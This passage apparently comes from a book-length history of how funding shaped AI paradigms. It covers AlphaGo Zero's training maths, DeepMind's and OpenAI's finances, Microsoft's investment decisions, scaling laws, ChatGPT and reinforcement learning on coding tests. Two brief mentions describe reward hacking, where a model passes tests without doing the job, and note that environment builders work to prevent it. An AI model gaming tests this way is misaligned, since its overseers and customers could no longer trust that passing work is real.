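A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, far too many for the kind of search that beat Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo Zero narrows the search with a neural network. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, which is a first guess at how good the move is, and gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).

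Before each move, the program explores the possible continuations 1,600 times. It decides which move to explore next by giving each a score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move).

Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and c is a constant. The second part of the score shrinks as the program tries a move more often, so the program also explores moves it has tried less.

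Suppose there are two sensible moves and c is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. The search has tried A 15 times, with an average value of 0.10, and B once, with a value of 0.20.

- A scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.30.
- B scores 0.20 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.60.

The program therefore explores B next. When it reaches a new position, it gets a value from the network instead of playing the game out to the end. It then includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there.

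Suppose the search ends with 400 tries of A and 1,200 of B. The search has corrected the network's first guess, and training makes the network learn from the correction. Its probabilities move from 0.8 and 0.2 towards 0.25 and 0.75. Training also compares the network's values with the final result. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to lose, its value for that position moves towards −1. Apart from a small penalty that discourages large weights, training reduces this error:

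error = (result − value)² − Σ (share of tries × log of the network's probability).

In the example, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second is about 1.26 and would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better probabilities to copy.

After playing 4.9 million training games in three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The method needs a clear winner and an exact simulator in which the program can try millions of moves without risk, but most paid work offers neither.

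### What Google paid for DeepMind and what it got

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Its early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI rather than to make a return. In December 2013 DeepMind reported that a single method had learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score, and had done better than a human expert on three of them. DeepMind had no product to sell when Google bought it a month later, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million.

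In a public interview that March, Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, gave a reason for buying DeepMind. He showed the Atari program playing and suggested that the same kind of learning could help people with their schedules and need for information. He was therefore hoping for a general method, and the games were a demonstration of it. Hassabis has said he sold because Google had the computing power he needed and he could stop raising money.

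DeepMind's published accounts show losses of £302 million in 2017, £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Its revenue came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet, and in 2019 the group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Not all of the losses came from games, because DeepMind also worked on medicine, protein structure and speech. Its largest expense was staff, at nearly £400 million in 2018.

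The most obvious return was prestige. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched the match against Lee. Two months later Google announced its Tensor Processing Unit and mentioned that AlphaGo had used the chip in the match, which was good publicity for a company that rents out computing. Prestige also helped DeepMind recruit, though it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of its salaries.

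DeepMind also saved Google some electricity. In 2016 it reported cutting the energy used to cool a data centre by 40 per cent, which reduced the centre's total overhead by 15 per cent. Across Google's data centres, this overhead was then about 12 per cent of the electricity the computers used. The same saving at every centre would have cut Google's 2014 consumption of 4.4 million megawatt-hours by about 70,000. At $70 a megawatt-hour, that is roughly $5 million a year, less than a week of DeepMind's 2018 losses. The savings came from networks that had learned from sensor records to predict a centre's energy use, not from self-play.

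### The 2016 deal with Microsoft

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Musk wanted a counterweight to DeepMind. In a December 2016 email, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI might not catch up.

Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, with Microsoft as a co-defendant. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 documents from the case and warned that they were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. TechCentral.ie expected Musk's lawyers to use Microsoft's emails of January 2018 to argue that the company paid only once a profit looked possible. The lawyers therefore had a reason to pick emails about money, and Microsoft may have discussed the technology in unpublished ones.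 The jury did not settle what the emails prove, because it rejected the claims for being filed too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, where it got $50 million of computing for $10 million. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. A year later, Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, described the deal as $10 million for $60 million of services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The two descriptions agree if Altman was counting only the $50 million discount.

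Other reports give the cost as $15 million, which is the loss Microsoft expected. If Microsoft received $10 million and lost $15 million, it spent about $25 million to provide services with a list price of $60 million. Tanzer's figure was a projection, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury that the company had absorbed a loss of that size, according to The American Bazaar. The hourly prices in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* imply a slightly smaller discount. OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for a graphics chip listed at $1.15, which is 21 per cent of the list price, whereas $10 million is 17 per cent of $60 million. Perhaps the discount was larger on other services.

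Microsoft's reasons in 2016 had little to do with games. A slide deck from that August, quoted by GeekWire, mentions a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips, a reputation for leadership in AI and the chance to take a well-known customer from Amazon.

### The $300 million request

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI agent beat a leading professional in a simplified one-on-one game. Nadella sent congratulations, and Altman soon asked him to support the full five-on-five game. Altman thought the project would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices and said OpenAI could pay for only a small part. OpenAI's total income that year was about $33 million, mostly donations.

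Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wanted the deal to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way. He was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense, but not to "take a complete bath". His team then estimated that Microsoft would lose about $150 million more than under the existing contract, and he called the deal a non-starter. That estimate is plausible, because at the 2016 ratio of cost to list price, $300 million of services would have cost Microsoft $125 million to provide.

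Altman then made a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share its technology in return for another $35–50 million in Azure credits. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay that much. This was the closest the Dota agents came to a market test, and the potential customer was a games business that already knew what they could do.

By January 2018, Microsoft's executives were asking what the company would learn from the project. Nadella complained that the company was only renting out discounted hardware and getting nothing back that helped its own work. He also thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft or among its other customers. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics chips) and had not done much for Microsoft's brand.

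Musk had been telling people that OpenAI was close to artificial general intelligence. Scott was "highly skeptical". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Shum thought Altman was "all about gaming", perhaps because of DeepMind. In the published emails, both men doubted that success at Dota would lead to anything more general, though neither predicted that the agents would fail at the game.

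Some of the executives also disliked the idea of machines beating people. Zander reported that Microsoft's marketing staff had taken earlier guidance from Nadella to mean that the company should not support such contests, which Zander thought was too literal a reading. Eric Horvitz, who later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, suggested that OpenAI work on AI that extends human intellect, but found little interest. He suspected that the Dota project was meant to show "how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. Horvitz was guessing about Musk's motives, but his comment is good evidence of what he himself wanted to fund.

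What kept the discussion going was the fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would leave "in a huff" and criticise Azure in public. Zander's worst case was that it would then invent something important and share it with a competitor. (An early version of Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) attributed this remark to Horvitz, and the site has corrected it.)

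Microsoft declined to pay for the project, and OpenAI took it to Google, which owned DeepMind. Microsoft had been watching Amazon as a competitor for the contract. According to GeekWire's trial coverage, Scott testified in 2026 that when he wrote about OpenAI's plans in March 2018, it had recently left Azure for Google.

According to OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, its five-player Dota 2 agents trained on Google's cloud, and only the earlier one-against-one agent had used Azure. Some accounts still credit Microsoft with the computing for the five-player agents, including PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*. The article quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that he telephoned Nadella in 2017 to ask for more discounted computing and that Nadella agreed. In an email after the call, Musk wrote only that Nadella would discuss it with his cloud team and that there was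 "a good chance".

### Beating the world champions

OpenAI's five-player Dota system, OpenAI Five, could not use AlphaGo Zero's method because a Dota player sees only part of the map and has to act many times a minute. A Dota game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go. OpenAI Five's network therefore chose each action directly, without searching ahead. Training made an action more likely if the game then went better than the network had predicted. Each update could change the probabilities only slightly, so a few lucky games could not ruin a good strategy.

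A win after 20,000 decisions gives very little information about which of them helped, so OpenAI's staff added smaller rewards for events such as collecting gold or killing an opponent. Human knowledge of the game therefore influenced the training, even though the agents did not learn from human games. They played about 80 per cent of their games against the current version of themselves and the rest against older versions, so that they could still beat strategies they had stopped using.

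In mid-2018 the system used 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores to play the equivalent of 180 years of Dota a day. It beat a team of strong players that August, then lost two games to professionals at the game's world championship. After more training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. By then it had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system.

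### Why nobody bought the skill

OpenAI Five could only play Dota, and only with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. It received the state of the game as thousands of numbers through a software connection, so it didn't have to interpret a screen. Whenever the game's publisher, Valve, changed the rules, or OpenAI changed the network, engineers had to transfer what the system had learned to a new version. They did this about every two weeks. An agent for another game, or for an office task, would have needed its own simulator, its own rewards and a lot of new training.

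Game companies were the natural customers for game-playing agents, but an opponent that wins 99 per cent of the time is not much fun to play against. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) describes the games industry as averse to risk and to changing how it works, which makes research hard to sell to it. By then, games were no longer the field of AI that large companies most wanted to invest in.

The Dota project was more useful to OpenAI itself. In its published account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that the 2017 results showed it would need far more computing than it had imagined. OpenAI published this account while defending its later change into a profit-making company, but Ilya Sutskever, its research director, had already written in a July 2017 email that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year.

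Scott eventually changed his mind about OpenAI and DeepMind, though not about games. In June 2019 he told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of the two laboratories' competition over game-playing stunts, and that this had been a mistake. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) quotes his explanation that he began to take them more seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the following month.

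### Would Microsoft's money have helped?

Microsoft's reasons for refusing in January 2018 are unusually well documented in emails from the time. The executives expected a large loss and little benefit to their own research, and they would have had the same objections to any customer who wanted that much computing at such a discount. The alternatives in the emails were Horvitz's idea of AI that works with people and keeping the $150 million. None of the published emails mentions a language model as a better use of the money, and OpenAI released its first GPT model only in June 2018, so Microsoft was not choosing between game-playing agents and language models.

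Microsoft's refusal probably made little difference to which paradigm became dominant. OpenAI had other patrons, including Musk and Valve's co-founder Gabe Newell, who gave it more than $20 million. It found another cloud provider and beat the world champions about fifteen months later. With Azure credits it might have won sooner, but it still would not have had a buyer for the system.

DeepMind is a better test of what generous funding could do for game-playing agents, since its owner accepted losses of about £1.25 billion in three years. It produced the world's best Go player and, in 2019, an agent that outranked 99.8 per cent of human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. It did not produce the general assistant that Page had hoped for in 2014. More years of funding might have done so, but each new game needed a simulator and a scoring rule, and no one had either for managing a person's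 schedule. Customers paid for reinforcement learning only after developers combined it with language models, which had already learned something about schedules from text.

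## Language models from Microsoft's first billion to ChatGPT, 2018–2023

In June 2018 OpenAI announced its five-player Dota agents and published a language model that became known as GPT-1. Training GPT-1 had taken a month on one machine with eight graphics chips, a tiny fraction of the equipment that the Dota agents were using. In July 2019 Microsoft, which had refused to pay for the Dota project, invested $1 billion in OpenAI. By early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and Google was reorganising its research to catch up with OpenAI's chatbot.

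### What a model learns by guessing the next word

IBM's speech recognisers predicted the next word by counting three-word sequences. GPT-1 made the same kind of prediction with a neural network that could use several hundred words of context. Its developers cut the training text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Back-propagation then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answers.

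The network was a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. When a transformer processes a word, it can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. During training it can also work on every position at once, which suits graphics chips.

To predict the next word well, a model has to learn more than grammar. OpenAI's researchers showed this by adding the word "very" to the end of sentences from film reviews and checking whether GPT-1 gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The model had not been trained to judge reviews, but it chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary text also contains many tasks with their solutions. OpenAI later pointed out, for example, that a question is often followed by its answer.

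For most tasks, GPT-1 still needed fine-tuning, a second, much shorter stage of training on labelled examples. After fine-tuning, it beat the previous best result on 12 of 15 measures, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The rival systems had mostly been built for a single task.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported that the model could translate, summarise and answer questions without fine-tuning, though far less well than specialised systems. On subjects well covered in its training data, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI expected such models to lead to writing assistants and better chatbots, but at first withheld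 the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

### One model for many customers

A company that wanted to sort its customers' complaints in 2018 usually had to pay people to label thousands of them, then train a system that could do nothing else. Brown, Mann and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that needing new data for each task limited the usefulness of language models. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and could often do a new task without such a dataset. The user writes an instruction, perhaps with ten to a hundred worked examples, and the model continues the pattern. Its weights don't change, so another customer can use the same model to write product descriptions.

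This changes the economics, because many buyers can share the cost of pretraining:

cost per customer = cost of pretraining / number of customers + cost of adapting the model.

Suppose pretraining a model costs $5 million and adapting it costs $10,000 per customer, while building a separate system for each customer costs $200,000. With ten customers, the shared model costs $510,000 per customer. With a hundred, it costs $60,000. The shared model becomes cheaper at 27 customers, and each additional customer lowers the average cost further. XCON never had this advantage because a bank could not use its rules for fitting disk drives into DEC's cabinets.

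The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, which rises with every question a customer asks. It also leaves out the people who wrote the training text. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, supplied 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix, and Wikipedia and two collections of books supplied another 19 per cent. The people who wrote this text supported an AI paradigm without meaning to, as did the gamers who paid for graphics chips.

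### The scaling law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's predictions improve as its developers spend more on training. Their measure was the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. When the amount of data and the size of the model were not holding it back, the loss followed a power law:

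loss = (constant / computing)^0.05.

Multiplying the computing by ten therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the law gives these figures:

| Computing | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 1 in 20 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 1 in 14 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 1 in 8 |

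These returns are poor by most standards, since halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. But they were predictable, and the trend had held while computing grew more than a millionfold. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A laboratory could therefore train some small models, draw the curve and estimate what a run costing a hundred times more would achieve, whereas the managers of DARPA's driverless vehicle had no comparable way to plan.

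An investor still could not tell from the curve what the model would be able to do. Customers pay for useful work rather than a lower loss, and the curve did not show whether an improvement from 1 in 20 to 1 in 14 would be enough to draft a usable contract. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and called for research on whether a lower loss led to better results on real tasks.

With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues found that the power law relating loss to computing held, with only slight departures, for another hundredfold increase in computing, and that scores on most tasks rose too. GPT-3 scored 86.4 per cent at supplying the last word of a passage, where the previous record was 68. Other researchers had recently cited that task as evidence that ever more hardware and data were "not the path forward". The loss was a good guide to general progress, but it was a poor guide to how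 well a model would work in a particular product. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored only 29.9, against 44.5 for a fine-tuned system that could look things up.

The law also has limits as a forecast. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory, treats such laws as local descriptions of experiments, since different conditions give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their law must eventually fail, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of training. (A petaflop-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) GPT-1 had used about one petaflop-day and GPT-3 used roughly 3,600, which was fairly close to the point where the law might fail, although they thought their estimate of that point could be off by a factor of ten.

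Their advice on how to spend the computing turned out to be wrong. They recommended using ten times as much computing to train a model about five times larger on only twice as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by a group at DeepMind, tested more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each. The group then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, using the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and did better than both Gopher and GPT-3. It also cost about a quarter as much to run as Gopher, because the computing needed to produce each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For two years, the largest laboratories had been training larger models than they needed to, so although their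 models improved with more spending, as the law predicted, they improved less than they could have.

### Why Microsoft said yes in 2019

Microsoft made its first investment six months before the scaling law paper came out, so the published law cannot explain the investment. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors and limit their profits. OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars over the coming years, largely for cloud computing, and donors were unlikely to give that much.

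In his June 2019 email *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Kevin Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI and explained what had alarmed him. Google had published the language model BERT the previous autumn. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, which made it good at interpreting text. Microsoft had the published design of the larger version, with 340 million weights, but took about six months to train a copy because its computing infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had meanwhile put similar models into its products. One of Microsoft's measures of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and Scott found the automatic completion in Gmail "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

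That month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, they wrote in their memo that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and short of experienced staff. Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer so demanding that Microsoft would learn what kind of computers to build. He had complained in 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft as just a source of graphics chips, but OpenAI's demand for chips was now part of the attraction.

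Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead, and according to Fortune, Gates warned that the company would burn the billion dollars. Nadella said in his deposition, as GeekWire reports, that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. This is the most direct statement that a funder chose the paradigm, but Nadella made it years later, as a witness for a defendant, after the choice had turned out well. Scott's email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time and gave language models as the reason he changed his mind. But most of the email is about Google's lead and Microsoft's weak infrastructure, and he might have written much the same if Google had pulled ahead with some other kind of model.

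The terms suited Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the cash might return to Microsoft as purchases of cloud services. Hood told colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its capped share of the profits. She thought the cap was not "terribly constraining" because it was higher than the value of 90 per cent of public companies. Microsoft had put in 85 per cent of the new company's capital, which effectively let it veto major changes to the company's structure.

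OpenAI said little about language models in its own announcement. It listed recent advances in vision, board games, robotic control and writing text, and attributed all of them to neural networks and growing amounts of computing (OpenAI, 2019). Publicly, at least, Microsoft was paying for large neural networks in general. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

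### The pressure to sell

In July 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license its technology instead. In June 2020 it released a product, an interface through which other companies could send text to GPT-3 and pay for the reply. Comeau (2020), in *OpenAI Releases General-Purpose API*, described it as "text in, text out" and contrasted it with the usual AI system, built for a single use. That month OpenAI gave revenue as one reason for the interface and added that the interface had "pushed us to sharpen our focus on general-purpose AI technology". This shows that customers were influencing the research before anyone could know how the product would do.

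Customers also influenced the training. GPT-3 often continued a request with more requests instead of carrying it out. In early 2022 OpenAI described a fairly cheap remedy that used reinforcement learning. People ranked several replies to the same request, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and the language model then learned to produce replies that this network scored highly. Many of the requests came from customers of the GPT-3 interface. OpenAI found that people preferred the replies of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model had less than a hundredth as many weights.

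Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2020. While the two companies were negotiating another investment in February 2021, Sam Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The deal, for up to $2 billion, closed the next month and stayed secret for almost two years. In June 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owned, previewed Copilot, a programming assistant that suggested the next lines of code. It used a descendant of GPT-3 trained on public code, and a year later GitHub began charging individual users $10 a month for it.

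Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI must reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales team and pursued business customers. Murati wrote the notes at the time, but they record Microsoft's demand only as Altman relayed it, and he had his own reasons to want the staff to sell.

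OpenAI probably missed the target by a long way. Fortune (2023) put its 2022 revenue at about $35 million, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft invested the $10 billion anyway in January 2023 (Bass, 2023, *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*). Negotiations had begun the previous summer, before ChatGPT's release, but by the time the deal closed, ChatGPT had given Microsoft a better reason to invest than OpenAI's sales did.

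### Fifty million people turned away

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Altman described it as existing technology, and some board members learned of it from Twitter. The model was an improved GPT-3 trained on human rankings, now with a simple chat window. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had six million users a day, the most its computers could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella had been pressing for a paid version, which went on sale on 1 February for $20 a month.

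Google had invented the transformer and had shown a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had let only small groups try it. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and in February 2023 Google announced a public chatbot, Bard. It had been cautious with LaMDA partly for commercial reasons. Google was already making a great deal of money from ordinary search, and John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company, told Reuters that February that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

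In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Brain laboratory, where the transformer came from, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. DeepMind was best known for playing Go, though it had also trained language models, including Gopher and Chinchilla. The merged laboratory's job was to build Gemini, Google's answer to OpenAI's models. Google had paid for DeepMind's research for a decade without asking for much of a product, but its priorities changed within five months of ChatGPT's launch.

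According to The Decoder, Google and Amazon copied Microsoft's approach by investing in start-ups such as Anthropic, partly to increase their own cloud sales. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 found that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material, rose roughly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell. A few very large deals account for much of the increase, so it is weak evidence about the average investor. Even so, companies working on other kinds of AI were competing for a shrinking share of the money.

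### Which came first, the money or the results

There is a reasonable case that language models became dominant because of money. Nadella testified that backing OpenAI was a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire. OpenAI also narrowed its work after the investment. It stopped competing at Dota in 2019 and had closed its robotics group by 2021. GPT-3 was a product it could sell to thousands of companies, and Microsoft wanted sales.

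The dates favour the other explanation, because the results came before the large sums. GPT-1 came out more than a year before Microsoft invested, and many university groups could have afforded the equipment to train it. GPT-2 came out five months before the deal. Google developed BERT and paid for it from its own profits, and BERT's success is what frightened Scott. DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion (roughly $1.6 billion) from 2017 to 2019, well over the amount Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, and its game-playing agents found no buyers. The comparison is loose because not all of that money went on games, but it makes it hard to argue that any well-funded paradigm would have done as well.

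Language models therefore attracted Microsoft's first billion dollars, which then determined how fast they grew. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 on donations. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had backed a laboratory no one else was willing to fund, a claim that helped Microsoft's case as a defendant. OpenAI might have found another cloud company, as it had for Dota. If it had found nobody, Google would still have had the transformer, BERT and the computers to train larger models. But Google had less reason to offer a chatbot to the public, so customers might have taken another year or two to discover that they wanted one.

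## Coding customers and the return of reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (RL) mainly to make ChatGPT's replies more helpful. In September 2024 it released o1, which it had trained with RL to work through hard problems in mathematics, science and programming before answering. Other developers soon followed. These were still pretrained language models, but RL became a much larger part of their training. Programming was one of the main subjects the models practised, and it was also work that customers would pay for.

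### How a model learns from tests

In RL with checkable rewards, a program tests the model's answers and bases the reward on whether they pass. A developer can therefore mark millions of answers without the human preference judgments used to train ChatGPT.

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. If the list has an odd number of items, the median is the middle one in order of size. If it has an even number, the median is the average of the middle two, which is easy to forget. The tests run the function on lists of both kinds and compare its results with the right ones. In a common version of the method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, training then goes through these steps:

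1. The model attempts the task several times, here eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Each attempt gets 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. Two of the eight pass.
3. The training program calculates the average mark, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the marks are. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
4. Each attempt's score is (mark − average) / standard deviation. A pass scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.
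5. Back-propagation adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to the scores.

Before it writes the function, the model writes out its working, called a chain of thought. The tests check only the function, but the adjustment also applies to the chain of thought. If both successful attempts began by listing awkward cases, such as a list with an even number of items, the model becomes more likely to start its next task that way. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that models trained like this "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning.

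The scores depend on how hard the task is for the model:

| Passes out of 8 | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect on the model, but the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Pretraining therefore has to come first. A network with random weights would almost never write a working function, while one trained on a lot of public code sometimes will. Developers also need a steady supply of harder tasks, because as the model improves, it starts to pass all eight attempts at the old ones.

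### Why code suits the method and also sells

Unlike a game, a programming task needs no special simulator, because any computer that can run the code will do. Many software projects already include tests, so a developer can remove a piece of working code, ask the model to replace it and run those tests. However, a model may find a way to pass them without doing the job, which is a form of reward hacking.

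Cheap checking also matters to the customer. The expected gain from giving a task to an AI agent is roughly

chance of success × value of the work − cost of checking − price of the attempt.

An agent that succeeds half the time can be worth paying for in programming but not in law, if legal work takes longer to check. Suppose the agent charges $10 to attempt a task that would take a person four hours at $75 an hour, so the work is worth $300. If a programmer can run the tests and read the code in 20 minutes, checking costs $25 and the expected gain is $150 − $25 − $10 = $115. If a lawyer needs three hours to check a memo against the cases it cites, checking costs $225 and the expected loss is $85.

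Code can be tested, which makes it good training material and also makes an unreliable coding agent worth paying for. It is therefore hard to tell whether AI developers chose to train on code because of customer demand or because code can be tested.

### What coding earns

The strongest evidence on revenue comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That was fourteen times the $1.16 billion from a year earlier, a figure reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss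 of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge.

These totals include every use of Claude. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, came out as a preview in February 2025, and Anthropic says in the filing that it "shifted the market's understanding" of AI. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that users of Claude's Enterprise plan who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, it would take more than 18 million of them to supply half of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year. These users are therefore unlikely to be the main source of revenue, though not all of the rest comes from coding, since some comes from individual subscribers and from companies that build Claude into their own products.

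Estimates for Claude Code alone are much less certain. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, put the product's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of the business coding market at 54 per cent. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's total annualised revenue at $47 billion in late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and attributes the growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code. Together, these figures would make Claude Code only about 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

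The $2.5 billion figure probably dates from earlier in the year, when the whole company was smaller. It also leaves out Anthropic's revenue from other firms' coding tools that can run on Claude, such as GitHub Copilot. Futurum Group adds that Anthropic's way of counting sales through partners inflates its totals compared with some competitors' totals. Coding is clearly a large part of the business and probably the largest, but these figures do not establish its share.

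### The market for training environments

The web supplied most of the text for pretraining, but it does not supply enough tasks with reliable grading, so developers buy them. These tasks are sold as part of an environment, which AI Engineer (2025) defines as a harness together with tasks and rewards. The harness is the software through which the model acts, such as a command line or a simulated email program.

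SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, lists Slack, Salesforce and Gmail among the programs that suppliers imitate. Suppliers can combine several of these imitations in one task. For instance, while the model is repairing code, a message in the imitation Slack may ask for an extra feature. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI laboratories and found that mathematics and coding came first and that office work is now growing quickly. The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, which takes many rounds of revision to prevent.

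The best-known spending figure, which Barber and Denain cite, comes from the technology news site The Information. It reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about as much as DARPA's Strategic Computing programme added to computing research in ten years, not adjusted for inflation. The report described a discussion, so Anthropic may have spent more or less.

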